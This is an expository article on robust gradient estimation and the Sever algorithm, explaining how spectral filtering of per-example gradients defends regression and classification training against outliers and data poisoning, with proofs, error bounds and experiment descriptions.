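# Robust gradient estimation as a defense for stochastic optimization

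## Training on poisoned data and why averaging gradients fails

Robust gradient estimation is a family of methods for training machine-learning models on data that contain outliers, which may be measurement errors or examples planted by an adversary. Most models learn by gradient descent. For each training example, the algorithm computes the direction in which to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on that example, then moves the parameters a small step along the average of these directions. A single example can shift this average by any amount, so a few bad examples can determine the final parameters. Robust methods either replace the average with an estimate that outliers can shift only slightly or delete the examples whose gradients distort the average.

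Two groups independently brought the idea to model training in 2018. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018), built a version of gradient descent around it. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, in *Sever* (2019, first version March 2018), built a procedure that wraps around an existing training method. The second group had two sorts of bad data in mind: biological measurements with systematic labelling errors, and data poisoning, in which an attacker slips fake examples into the training set, for instance by opening a fake user account. Both groups relied on recent results about estimating averages in high dimensions, a field that Diakonikolas and Kane survey in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019).

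### Training as minimizing an average

A training example z is usually a pair: an input x, which is a list of numbers, and an output y. A loss ℓ(w; z) measures how badly a model with parameters w does on z. Linear regression, which predicts y by the weighted sum w·x, will serve as the running example. Its usual loss is the squared error,

ℓ(w; (x, y)) = ½ (w·x − y)².

What the learner wants to make small is the population risk, the expected loss over the clean data distribution P:

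R(w) = E[ℓ(w; z)], with z drawn from P.

The learner cannot compute R because it does not know P, so it minimizes the average loss on its n examples instead. This is called empirical risk minimization.

The gradient of the loss on one example i, at the current parameters, is the per-example gradient gᵢ(w). For squared loss it is the prediction error times the input, gᵢ(w) = (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. With a single input feature, w = 0, x = 2 and y = 3, it equals −6, and the negative sign means that raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats the step

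wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ(wₜ),

where η is a small step size. If the parameters have to stay inside some allowed set, projected gradient descent adds a move back to the nearest allowed point after each step. Stochastic gradient descent averages over a small random batch at each step, which is far cheaper and points the same way on average.

Suppose the clean data follow y = w*·x + e, where w* is the true parameter vector, the inputs have mean zero and covariance Σ, and e is independent noise with mean zero. Then R(w) equals ½ (w − w*)ᵀ Σ (w − w*) plus a constant, and its gradient is Σ(w − w*). The gradient is zero at w*, and only there if the inputs vary in every direction.

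### What a single example can do

Suppose 999 of 1,000 examples, each with one input feature, lie exactly on the line y = x, with squared inputs that average 1. At w = 0 the gradients of these clean examples average −1, so the step should raise w. An adversary supplies the last example, x = 50 and y = −100, whose gradient is 50 · (0 + 100) = 5,000. This one gradient shifts the average over all 1,000 examples by 5, from about −1 to about +4, so the step lowers w.

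Later steps do not undo the damage. The least-squares slope for the whole set is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², or (999 − 5,000)/(999 + 2,500) ≈ −1.14, while the clean examples alone give 1. Smaller batches do not help either. In batches of 100, the bad example appears about one time in ten, but it shifts the average gradient by 50 when it does.

No fixed reweighting of the gradients repairs this. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* contains a short proof for distributed training, where many machines each send a gradient vector to a central server and one of them, the "Byzantine" one, may send anything. Suppose that the server adds up the vectors V₁, …, Vₙ with fixed nonzero weights λ₁, …, λₙ. Whoever controls the last machine picks any target U and sends

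Vₙ = (1/λₙ) · (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁),

and the weighted sum is then exactly U. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) therefore rules out every linear rule at once, plain averaging included.

A data poisoner has less freedom than a rogue machine because he must submit an example, and must do so before training starts. In linear regression, having to submit an example limits him little. He can produce a chosen gradient U at parameters w by submitting the input x = U with the output y = w·U − 1, which makes the prediction error 1 and the gradient U. Having to submit it before training limits him more, because an example's gradient changes with w. For instance, the point (50, −100) has a gradient of zero at w = −2, where the fitted line passes through it. A poisoned example therefore pulls the parameters towards certain values, and one that looks extreme early in training may look harmless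 later.

Deleting gradients that lie far from the rest would work against the value of 5,000, but it fails in high dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why with a cloud of points that has variance 1 in each of d directions. A typical clean point lies about √d from the center. An adversary can put a share ε of bad points at that same distance, all on one side, and move the mean by about ε√d. With 10,000 parameters and 1% bad points, the mean shifts by 1, as much as the spread of the clean data in any direction, even though the bad points are no farther out than typical clean points. Looking for an unusual direction works better, so the spectral filter finds the direction of greatest variance and removes points with large projections on it.

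### How much power the adversary has

The contamination fraction ε is the share of training examples that an adversary controls. Theorists mostly use two models of what the adversary may do with it. In Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the examples come from the mixture

P_ε = (1 − ε) P + ε Q,

where Q can be any distribution. Each example is clean with probability 1 − ε, and the number of bad ones is εn on average. The adversary chooses Q without seeing the clean examples and cannot take any of them away.

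The strong contamination model starts with n clean examples drawn from a distribution P. An adversary inspects all of them and replaces any εn with arbitrary ones, and the learning algorithm receives the result. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) calls this the standard model of algorithmic robust statistics.

An adversary's ability to delete data matters as much as its ability to inspect it. If 60 of 10,000 emails contain a rare word that marks a certain fraud, a strong adversary with ε = 1% can replace all 60, removing all evidence of the word's meaning, and still have 40 replacements left. A Huber adversary can add misleading emails but leaves nearly all of the informative ones in place. Someone who can only post content that others later collect is closer to Huber's adversary, and someone with access to the stored dataset is closer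 to the strong one. Prasad and colleagues prove their results under Huber contamination, and Diakonikolas and colleagues prove theirs under strong contamination, though in the latter's experiments the attacker only adds points.

Under either model, some error remains no matter how much data the learner collects. Suppose one clean distribution always gives 0, and another gives 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The second has mean 0.1 and variance just under 1. An adversary with a budget of about 1% can turn every 10 into a 0, so the two cases produce identical data. Any estimate of the mean is then off by at least 0.05 in one of them.

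In the same construction, making the rare values larger widens the gap between the two means without limit, so some assumption on the clean data is necessary. The usual one is a gradient covariance bound σ², meaning that at the parameters in question, the variance of clean per-example gradients is at most σ² in every direction. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the unavoidable error in estimating a mean is then of order σ√ε, and that efficient algorithms achieve this order in any dimension. For Gaussian data, the unavoidable error is smaller, of order ε.

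### When a solution counts as good

Training rarely ends at an exact minimum, so the theory needs a measure of "close enough". Diakonikolas and colleagues call w a γ-approximate critical point of a function f if

v · ∇f(w) ≥ −γ

for every direction v of length 1 in which a small move stays inside the allowed set. In plain words, no small allowed move lowers f faster than at rate γ. Where every direction is allowed, this just means that the gradient has length at most γ. The extra wording is for the edges: if f(w) = w and w must lie between 0 and 1, then w = 0 is a critical point although the slope there is 1, because the only way down leads out of the set.

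For a general loss a critical point may be a poor solution, and convexity is what makes it a good one. A function f is strongly convex with parameter ξ > 0 if

f(w) ≥ f(u) + ∇f(u)·(w − u) + (ξ/2) ‖w − u‖² for all allowed w and u,

and smooth with parameter β if

f(w) ≤ f(u) + ∇f(u)·(w − u) + (β/2) ‖w − u‖².

Strong convexity means that the function's curvature is at least ξ in every direction, so it has no flat valley of equally good parameters. Smoothness means that its curvature is at most β, so a step of modest size does not overshoot. In linear regression, ξ and β are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the input covariance Σ. Their ratio β/ξ is the condition number κ.

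Under these properties, a small gradient implies a small error. Along the straight line from a γ-approximate critical point w of a convex risk R to its minimizer w*, the slope starts at −γ or higher and never decreases, so R can fall by at most γ times the distance between w and w*. If R is also strongly convex, the slope rises by at least ξ per unit of distance, so it reaches zero within a distance γ/ξ. With γ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.5, w lies within 0.2 of w*.

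### The population gradient is a mean

The whole approach rests on one identity. Under mild conditions the gradient of an expected loss is the expected gradient:

∇R(w) = E[∇ℓ(w; z)].

At any fixed w, the gradient the learner needs, ∇R(w), is the mean of a random vector, and the per-example gradients of the clean data are samples of that vector. Each training example yields one gradient, so if a share ε of the examples is bad, at most a share ε of the gradients is bad. Finding ∇R(w) from poisoned data is therefore a robust mean estimation problem, in which the learner must estimate the mean of the clean points from a sample that contains outliers. Any method that solves this problem can be used for regression, classification or a neural network, because its only input is a list of vectors.

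Prasad and colleagues present this as a change of perspective on classical robust statistics. Statisticians had long tried to make the objective robust by replacing the average loss with something less sensitive to outliers. The versions with the strongest guarantees led to nonconvex problems that no known algorithm solves efficiently. Prasad and colleagues instead keep the average loss and make each descent step robust.

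The idea had forerunners in 2017. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant gave a robust method for convex losses that works even when most of the data are bad, but it requires solving a very large optimization problem. For distributed training, *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* has the server divide the incoming gradients into groups, average each group, and step along the geometric median of the group averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. The two 2018 works added the link to the new high-dimensional mean estimators.

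The reduction is harder to apply in training because the gradients change with w. In linear regression, a clean example has the gradient (x·(w − w*) − e) x, which depends on how far w is from the true parameter w*. Diakonikolas and Kane show that if the inputs have bounded fourth moments, the variance of these gradients in any direction is at most of order 1 + ‖w − w*‖². Far from w*, the clean gradients vary widely, so corrupted ones are harder to detect. Training therefore needs a guarantee that holds at every w the descent might visit, which is stronger than a guarantee for a single mean.

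### Repairing each step or filtering and retraining

A learner can use this observation during training by running a robust mean estimator on the per-example gradients at every step and updating the parameters with the result. Prasad and colleagues do this in their robust gradient descent, and Diakonikolas and colleagues describe a version of it. The alternative, used in Sever, is to train as usual on all the data, examine the per-example gradients at the final parameters, delete suspicious examples, and retrain until the check finds no more to delete.

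Checking only at the end can suffice because of how the filter behaves. Ordinary training stops at parameters w where the average gradient of the remaining examples, good and bad, is close to zero. If the filter finds too much variance in some direction, it removes, on average, at least as many bad examples as good ones, and the next round of training starts with much of the poisoned data gone. Otherwise the variance is small in every direction, which guarantees that the average gradient is within order σ√ε of the population gradient. Since the average gradient is nearly zero, so is the population gradient, and w is an approximate critical point of the population risk.

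Diakonikolas and colleagues prefer to filter after training, mainly because it takes less computation. Stochastic gradient descent with batches of 100 processes 100 examples per step, whereas a robust estimate over a dataset of a million processes all of them at every step. In their experiments only a few rounds of filtering removed any points, so retraining multiplied the computation of ordinary training by a small constant. Filtering after training also treats the learner as a black box, which let them use optimized software for regression and classification.

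Estimating the gradient robustly at every step requires a weaker assumption about the data than filtering and retraining does. At each w, a share 1 − ε of the examples must have well-behaved gradients, but this set may differ from one w to the next because the method starts afresh each time. Filtering and retraining needs a single set of examples that behaves well at every w. If a clean example has a huge gradient at just one stage of training, the step-by-step method loses a little accuracy at that stage, whereas a filter run at that stage may delete the example permanently.

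## Finding poisoned gradients by the variance they add

Whether a learner repairs every step or filters after training, outliers may have moved the average gradient, and the learner has no clean average to compare it with. But the learner can measure how widely the gradients spread, and a small group of outliers cannot move the average far without widening that spread.

### How a shifted mean adds variance

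Fix the parameters w, so that each example contributes one gradient. Suppose that the clean gradients have mean μ and variance s² along a unit vector u. Suppose also that the outliers, a share ε of all gradients, sit at μ + Du, a distance D from the clean mean. The average of all gradients is then μ + εDu, so the outliers shift it by δ = εD. Measured from this shifted average, the outliers lie (1 − ε)D away on one side, and the clean gradients lie εD away, on average, on the other. The variance along u is therefore

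(1 − ε)(s² + ε²D²) + ε(1 − ε)²D² = (1 − ε)s² + ε(1 − ε)D².

The last term is the variance that the outliers add. Since D = δ/ε, it equals (1 − ε)δ²/ε. For example, if 1% of the gradients shift the mean by 0.5, they must lie 50 away from the clean mean, and they add about 25 to the variance.

Now suppose that the variance along u is at most cσ², where σ² is the gradient covariance bound and c is a constant. Then (1 − ε)δ²/ε ≤ cσ², which gives

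δ ≤ σ√(cε/(1 − ε)).

The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. The bound also holds when the outliers are scattered. D is then the distance from the clean mean to the mean of the outliers, u points from one to the other, and the scatter of the outliers around their own mean only adds variance. The direction u is unknown, but the learner can find the direction of greatest variance. If the variance there is at most cσ², it is at most cσ² along u as well.

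### Why gradient length is a poor test

In an example with 10,000 gradients and d = 100 parameters, 9,000 gradients are clean and come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction (σ = 1). The other 1,000 are outliers, all at the point 10u for some unit vector u. A typical clean gradient has length √d = 10, and nearly all clean lengths fall between 8 and 12. The outliers have length exactly 10, so any length limit low enough to remove them would also remove about half of the clean gradients.

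The outliers still shift the mean by 0.1 × 10 = 1, which matches the earlier estimate of ε√d. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that two popular substitutes for the mean have the same weakness. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, may be off by about ε in every coordinate, and these d errors combine to a distance of ε√d. The geometric median can be off by the same order if all outliers lie in one direction.

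The outliers can be detected because they raise the variance along u to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9.9, while the variance in every perpendicular direction is 0.9. With 10,000 parameters, the adversary could place the outliers at 100u without making them unusually long. This would shift the mean by 10, but it would also raise the variance along u to about 901. A larger model lets the adversary move the mean further, but doing so makes the outliers easier to find.

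Some outliers do little harm. If the 1,000 outliers pointed in random directions at distance 10, their effects on the mean would mostly cancel, shifting it by only about 0.03. They would also add just 0.1 to the variance in each direction, too little for any test to detect. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore look only for groups of outliers that shift the mean in the same direction, rather than trying to find every outlier.

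### The filter, step by step

The spectral filter turns this observation into a procedure. In the form that Diakonikolas and colleagues use in Sever, it works as follows.

1. Center the gradients by subtracting their average ĝ from each one.
2. Find the unit vector v along which the centered gradients vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centered gradients.
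3. Give each gradient the outlier score τᵢ = (v · (gᵢ − ĝ))². The average of the scores is the variance along v.
4. If the average score is at most a cutoff cσ², stop.
5. Otherwise, draw a threshold T uniformly between 0 and the largest score, delete every gradient whose score is at least T, and return to step 1.

Sever retrains the model before each new round, and a learner who only wants the mean simply recomputes it. (The printed pseudocode for Sever compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ, but the proof requires comparing their average with a multiple of σ².)

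In the example with 100 parameters, v equals u, and the average of all gradients lies at 1 along it. Each outlier scores (10 − 1)² = 81. The 9,000 clean gradients score 1 + 1² = 2 on average, and hardly any score above 25. The largest score is therefore 81, and since the threshold can't exceed it, the first round deletes all the outliers. It also deletes a clean gradient with score τ with probability τ/81. On average, this deletes 2/81 of the clean gradients, or about 220.

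The share of clean gradients that the filter deletes varies a lot from draw to draw. About two times in three, T is above 25 and the filter deletes almost no clean gradients. About one time in twenty, T is below 4 and the filter deletes at least 16% of them. Either way, the remaining gradients have a variance of at most about 1 in every direction, so the filter stops in the next round.

### Why the random threshold favors clean gradients

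If we assume only a bound on the covariance, no score is high enough to prove that a gradient is an outlier, because a clean distribution may produce rare gradients with very large projections. A fixed threshold could therefore delete clean gradients and miss outliers just under it. The random threshold deletes each gradient with probability equal to its score divided by the largest score, so the expected numbers of outliers and clean gradients deleted are proportional to the total score of each group. To show that the filter deletes at least as many outliers as clean gradients in expectation, it is therefore enough to prove that outliers account for at least half of the total score whenever the filter deletes anything.

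The proof in Sever sets the cutoff at 12σ². Suppose G clean gradients and B outliers remain, and let Δ be the distance along v between the average of all remaining gradients and the average of the clean ones. The average clean score is the variance of the clean gradients along v plus Δ². Earlier rounds may have deleted some clean gradients, which can slightly raise the variance of the others, so the proof bounds this variance by 2σ². The proof then splits into two cases.

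If Δ is less than 2σ, the average clean score is at most 2σ² + 4σ² = 6σ². The filter has not stopped, so the average score over all gradients is above 12σ². The clean gradients therefore account for less than half of the total score.

If Δ is at least 2σ, the clean gradients score at most 1.5Δ² on average and 1.5Δ²G in total. Their average lies Δ to one side of the overall average, so the outliers' average must lie ΔG/B to the other side. The outliers therefore score at least Δ²(G/B)² on average and Δ²G²/B in total. The outliers' total exceeds the clean total as long as the clean gradients outnumber the outliers by more than 1.5 to 1.

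One round therefore deletes, in expectation, at least as many outliers as clean gradients. To extend this to many rounds, the proof tracks the number of outliers still present plus the number of clean gradients deleted so far. This sum starts at no more than εn and on average never rises. A standard inequality for such processes implies that, with probability at least 9/10, the sum never exceeds 10εn. With 1% contamination, the filter might therefore delete clean gradients amounting to as much as 10% of the data. This version of the proof also assumes that two thirds of the data always remain, which limits it to contamination of about 3% or less.

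Deleting clean gradients also shifts the mean, and the variance formula bounds this shift. Suppose the filter deletes a share η of the clean gradients, and let D be the distance between the means of the deleted and kept ones. The clean variance is at most σ², so η(1 − η)D² ≤ σ². The mean of the kept clean gradients then differs from the full clean mean by ηD ≤ σ√(η/(1 − η)). This bound is σ/3 when η = 10%. The final error combines this shift with the error from the remaining outliers, and both are of order σ√ε.

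### What the cutoff lets through

The filter in Sever comes from earlier work on estimating means. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) proved that filtering with a random threshold estimates a mean to within order σ√ε when the covariance is bounded, using about (d/ε) log d samples. They set the cutoff at 9 for data with σ = 1.

The choice of cutoff matters. In the running example, the variance along u is 9.9, so a cutoff of 9 triggers the filter, while a cutoff of 12 leaves the outliers in place and the mean shifts by 1. An adversary who knows that the cutoff is 9 can move the outliers in to 9.4u, where they shift the mean by 0.94 and the variance is only 8.85. The filter therefore limits the shift to that level but doesn't eliminate it. This limit doesn't grow with the size of the model, whereas an adversary facing only a length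 limit could shift the mean by 10 in a model with 10,000 parameters.

Diakonikolas and colleagues reported in 2017 that a naive implementation of the theoretical algorithm often removed no outliers in realistic settings, so they added heuristics. For data with roughly Gaussian tails, they replaced the random threshold with a comparison between the observed and expected tails, and they adjusted the expected tail until the filter removed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the contamination fraction. They also centered the projected points at their median, which outliers disturb less than the mean.

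With these changes, they tested the filter on synthetic data with 100 to 400 dimensions, drawing 90% of the samples from a Gaussian and the rest (ε = 0.1) from a noise distribution. They compared each estimate with the average of the clean samples. The errors of the plain mean, pruning of distant points, the geometric median and RANSAC (which fits random subsets in the hope that one contains no outliers) all grew with the dimension. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the clean average at every dimension. However, the noise came from fixed distributions, so this test does not measure how much an adversary gains by adjusting the outliers to the cutoff.

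### Why σ√ε is the limit, and what stronger assumptions buy

If the covariance bound is the only assumption, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than σ√ε. The earlier example, which compared a value that is always 0 with one that is occasionally 10, extends to any ε and σ if the rare value is σ/√ε and has probability ε. The two means then differ by σ√ε, so any estimate is off by at least half of that in one of the two cases. The adversary erased the rare values in the earlier example, but can instead add them to data that are all 0. The limit therefore holds even under Huber contamination, where the adversary can only add points.

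The filter is subject to the same ambiguity, because a rare group of clean examples can look exactly like a planted one. A genetics study had shown that plotting the genetic data of about 1,400 Europeans along the two main directions of variation gives a rough map of Europe. In their 2017 work, Diakonikolas and colleagues added outliers to these data and applied a version of the filter for estimating covariances. They recovered most of the map, which simple pruning did not. But the filter also removed real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey, and the dataset had only four people from Turkey. In model training, the filter would similarly remove rare but legitimate kinds of examples.

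Stronger assumptions about the clean data rule out some of the ambiguous cases. The table, which follows Diakonikolas and Kane, gives the error that efficient algorithms reach, up to constant factors. "Sub-Gaussian" means that the probability of large values falls off at least as fast as for a Gaussian, and "identity covariance" means that the variance is exactly 1 in every direction.

| Assumption on the clean data | Order of the error | At ε = 1% | Samples needed (up to log factors) |
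|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.1σ | d/ε |
| Identity covariance, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | d/ε^(3/2) |
| Identity covariance, sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | d/ε² |

Much of the gain comes from knowing the clean variance. If the learner knows only that the clean variance is at most σ², the clean gradients may vary little along u, and outliers can add variance there without exceeding the bound. If the learner knows that the clean variance is 1, the cutoff can sit just above 1. In the running example, the clean gradients contribute 0.9 to the variance along u, so a cutoff of 1.1 lets the outliers add at most 0.2. They can then shift the mean by at most √(0.2 × 0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.15, compared with 0.95 under a cutoff of 9. Light tails also help, because an adversary who deletes the most extreme clean points moves the mean of a Gaussian only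 slightly but could move the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution by σ√ε.

Gradients seldom meet these stronger conditions. In linear regression, a gradient is the product of the input and the prediction error, so its tails are heavier than Gaussian even when the inputs and the noise are both Gaussian. Its covariance also changes with the parameters. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore assume only a covariance bound in Sever. They note that every known algorithm with an error below order √ε either relies on strong assumptions, such as Gaussian data, or requires a lot of computation.

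### Why the search does not get stuck

*Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) explains the filter's success in terms of optimization. Each gradient gets a weight qᵢ between 0 and 1/((1 − ε)n), and the weights sum to 1. Let F(q) be the largest variance of the weighted gradients in any direction. The goal is to make F(q) small, which is possible because putting equal weight on the clean gradients gives F ≤ σ². But the problem is not convex, since the variance is a concave function of the weights even in one dimension. A method that improves the weights step by step might therefore stop at a bad solution.

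Zhu and colleagues identify the property that prevents this. They call a vector g(q), with one entry per gradient, a generalized quasi-gradient with parameter C if, for all allowed weights q and p,

Σᵢ gᵢ(q)(qᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ 0 implies F(q) ≤ C · F(p).

For mean estimation, the outlier scores form such a vector. If their average under q is no higher than their average under p, then the variance under q is at most C times the variance under p.

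The proof uses the link between shift and variance again. Write a² for F(q) and b² for F(p). The average score under q is a². The average of the same scores under p is at most b² plus the squared distance between the two weighted means. Both sets of weights come from deleting a share ε of the same data, so they overlap heavily, and the variance argument bounds the distance between their means by (a + b)√k, where k = ε/(1 − 2ε). Hence a² ≤ b² + k(a + b)². Moving b² to the left and dividing by a + b leaves a − b ≤ k(a + b), which rearranges to

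a/b ≤ (1 + k)/(1 − k) = (1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε).

C is the square of this ratio, about 1.65 at ε = 0.1.

The learner does not know the clean weights, so it cannot check the condition against them. It can instead run a low-regret algorithm, which shifts weight from high-scoring to low-scoring gradients. Over many rounds, the algorithm's average score is at most slightly higher than that of any fixed set of weights, including the clean weights, so the condition nearly holds in some round. The learner recognizes such a round by computing F(q).

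The ratio becomes infinite at ε = 1/3, and an example with three points shows why. Two clean points lie close together on a line, with an outlier far to their right, and each point holds a third of the data. Suppose the current weights ignore the left clean point and split evenly between the other two. The weighted mean then lies halfway between the right clean point and the outlier. The ignored clean point is farthest from this mean and has the highest score, so moving a little weight to it raises the variance. The search is therefore stuck, and the adversary can move the outlier, and the estimate with it, arbitrarily far.

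Starting from equal weights avoids this problem. Zhu and colleagues analyze a version of the filter that multiplies each gradient's weight by 1 − τᵢ/τₘₐₓ in every round, where τₘₐₓ is the largest score, and then rescales the weights. The fraction of weight a gradient loses equals its probability of deletion under the random threshold. The highest-scoring gradient loses all of its weight in each round, which limits the number of rounds to order εn, where ε is the contamination fraction. They prove that this filter works for every ε below 1/2 with a cutoff of 2(1 − ε)σ²/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 2.8σ² at ε = 0.1. The error bound at ε = 0.1 is just under σ. No method can work beyond 1/2, because the outliers could then form a plausible dataset of their own. As ε approaches 1/2, the filter's error bound grows faster than the theoretical limit, which is of order σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)). Zhu and colleagues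 left open whether an efficient algorithm can match that limit over the whole range.

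## The Sever algorithm and its tests

The spectral filter works on a fixed list of vectors. In training, these vectors are gradients that depend on the model's parameters, and outliers influence those parameters before any filtering. Sever therefore refits the model and recomputes every gradient after each round of filtering.

### The algorithm

Sever needs the training examples, an ordinary training method, and the gradient covariance bound σ². It then runs as follows.

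1. Let S be the set of all n examples.
2. Run the training method on S to get parameters w.
3. Compute the per-example gradient at w for every example in S.
4. Run one round of the spectral filter on these gradients, with a cutoff of 12σ² for the average outlier score.
5. If the filter deleted nothing, return w and stop. Otherwise remove the deleted examples from S and go back to step 2.

In linear regression, step 2 can solve for the least-squares parameters exactly. The average gradient is then zero, and the score of example i is (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² (v·xᵢ)², where v is the direction in which the gradients vary most. An example scores high only if the model fits it badly and its input has a large component along v.

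The printed pseudocode mistakenly uses the sum of the scores instead of their average. The sum grows with the number of examples, so a filter built this way would keep deleting clean data long after the last outlier was gone. In their appendix, Diakonikolas and colleagues use the average but mistakenly print the cutoff as 12σ instead of 12σ².

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers any loss that is bounded below on a closed set of allowed parameters, whether or not it is convex. It assumes that the training method returns a γ-approximate critical point of the average loss on whatever examples it receives, which stochastic gradient descent usually does. It also assumes that at least (1 − ε)n of the examples are "good", in the sense that at every allowed w

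- the variance of the good gradients is at most σ² in every direction, and
- the average of the good gradients lies within σ√ε of the population gradient ∇R(w).

Sever then returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate critical point of the population risk with probability at least 9/10, provided that ε is below a small constant. The O(σ√ε) term is at most a constant times σ√ε, and that constant does not depend on the number of parameters. The probability is only over the random thresholds, because the two conditions already cover everything that matters about the data.

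How many examples does a learner need before the two conditions hold? Diakonikolas and colleagues check them on a fine grid of parameter values and directions, then use the smoothness of the losses to cover the points in between. The grid has exponentially many points in the number of parameters d, so the sample size must grow at least in proportion to d. Their bound is of order

n ≈ (d L² / (σ²ε)) · log(rβL / (σ²ε)),

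where r is the diameter of the allowed set, β limits how fast a gradient can change with w, and L limits how far any single clean gradient may lie from the population gradient.

The factor L² makes this bound demanding in high dimensions. If clean gradients have variance of order σ² in every direction, a typical one lies about σ√d from the mean, so L² is at least of order dσ² and n grows like d²/ε. With 100 parameters and 1% contamination, that is a million examples before counting the logarithm and the constants. Assuming any finite L is also stronger than assuming bounded variance. For regression and classification, Diakonikolas and colleagues use specific arguments instead of this general one.

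### Removing outliers or certifying the gradient

In each round, the filter either deletes examples or stops. As discussed in the previous section, it deletes mostly outliers, and with probability 9/10 it deletes at most 10εn clean examples in total. Each round that deletes anything removes at least the highest-scoring example, so the algorithm stops after at most n rounds.

If the filter deletes nothing, the small variance guarantees that the average gradient of the remaining examples is close to the population gradient ∇R(w). Let δ be the distance between them. To bound δ, the proof projects each example's gradient minus ∇R(w) onto the direction from ∇R(w) to the average gradient. The sum of these projections over the remaining examples equals the sum over all good examples, minus the sum over the deleted good ones, plus the sum over the remaining outliers. The proof bounds each of these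 three sums with the second condition or with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which m numbers whose squares add up to Q have a sum of at most √(mQ).

- All good examples together contribute at most nσ√ε, by the second condition.
- The deleted good examples number at most 10εn, and their squares add up to at most about nσ². They contribute at most √(10εn · nσ²) ≈ 3.2nσ√ε.
- The remaining outliers number at most εn. Because the filter stopped, the squares of all remaining gradients add up to at most n(12σ² + δ²). The outliers therefore contribute at most n√ε · (3.5σ + δ).

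The unknown δ appears on both sides of the resulting inequality, but on the right it is multiplied by the small factor √ε, so one can solve for it. At ε = 1%, at least 89% of the examples remain, and the inequality becomes 0.89δ ≤ 0.77σ + 0.1δ. This bounds δ by just under σ, or about ten times σ√ε. After training, no allowed move lowers the average loss of the remaining examples faster than at rate γ, so none can lower the population risk faster than at rate γ + δ, which is the claim of the theorem.

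### From critical points to low risk

For convex losses, a corollary turns the critical point into a bound on the risk itself. Let the allowed parameters form a convex set of radius r, and let w* be the best of them. Then, again with probability 9/10,

R(w) − R(w*) = O((σ√ε + γ) r) if R is convex, and

R(w) − R(w*) = O((εσ² + γ²)/ξ) if R is strongly convex with parameter ξ.

Both bounds follow from moving along the straight line from w to w*, as in the first section. Suppose that w is a 0.1-approximate critical point and r = 10. Two allowed points are at most 20 apart, so convexity alone limits the excess risk to 20 × 0.1 = 2. If R is also strongly convex with ξ = 0.5, the bound in the proof is 2 × 0.1²/0.5 = 0.04. Strong convexity also improves the dependence on contamination. If γ is negligible, reducing ε by a factor of 100 divides the first bound by only 10 but the second by 100.

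These bounds assume one σ for the whole allowed set, but in linear regression the clean gradients spread out as w moves away from w*. The appendix therefore allows a standard deviation of up to σ₀ + σ₁‖w − w*‖ and handles the growth by running Sever repeatedly. After one run on a set of radius r, strong convexity guarantees that w* lies within 2γ′/ξ of the result, where γ′ = γ + O((σ₀ + σ₁r)√ε). The learner shrinks the allowed set to a ball of that radius and runs Sever again, now with a smaller worst-case variance. The radius at least halves each time until it reaches the order of (σ₀√ε + γ)/ξ, so going from 1,000 down to 1 takes about ten runs. The procedure works only if ξ is at least a constant times σ₁√ε, because with weaker curvature the new ball might be no smaller than the old one. The theorem for linear regression uses this procedure.

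### The version used in practice

The filter's cutoff depends on σ, which a learner seldom knows. For their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that removes the fraction p of examples with the highest scores, refits the model, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds.

The proof does not cover this version, which omits the random threshold and the stopping test that the proof needs. The random threshold ensures that deletions fall on outliers at least as often as on clean examples. Without it, the top share p may consist entirely of clean examples if the clean data are heavy-tailed. The stopping test certifies the final gradient, but the simple version returns its last model without testing it. A fixed number of rounds also limits the number of directions covered. If an adversary splits the outliers into ten groups that each pull in a different direction,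 four rounds may leave six groups in place.

The simple version needs the contamination fraction instead of σ, and the experimenters set p using the true fraction. They also tuned the regularization strength on uncorrupted data. A defender with a suspicious dataset has neither the true fraction nor uncorrupted data to tune on.

### Ridge regression

The first tests used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of w. One dataset was synthetic, with 5,000 training examples, 500 independent Gaussian features and outputs given by a linear rule plus a little noise. The other came from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and had 3,084 training examples, 1,000 test examples and 410 features.

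The attack aimed to make the model predict zero for everything. If there are m outliers, each has the input and output

x_bad = (1/(αm)) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and y_bad = −β,

where the sum runs over the clean data. At w = 0 the clean gradients add up to −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and the outliers' gradients add up to (β/α) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. For α = β they cancel exactly, and w = 0 minimizes the loss on the combined data. Larger values of both settings make the outliers' inputs shorter and their outputs larger, so the attacker can trade one kind of conspicuousness for the other. The experimenters tuned α and β separately and added a little noise to each outlier. The attack did damage once outliers made up about 2% of the synthetic data or 5% of the drug data.

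The experiments compared Sever with training on all the data, with RANSAC, and with four filters that had the same form as Sever but used a different score: the input's distance from the average input, the loss, the length of the gradient, or the gradient's distance from the average gradient. Each filter ran for four rounds and removed a share ε/2 of the examples each time. This removes about twice as many examples as there are outliers, so even a filter with a perfect score would remove roughly one clean example for every outlier.

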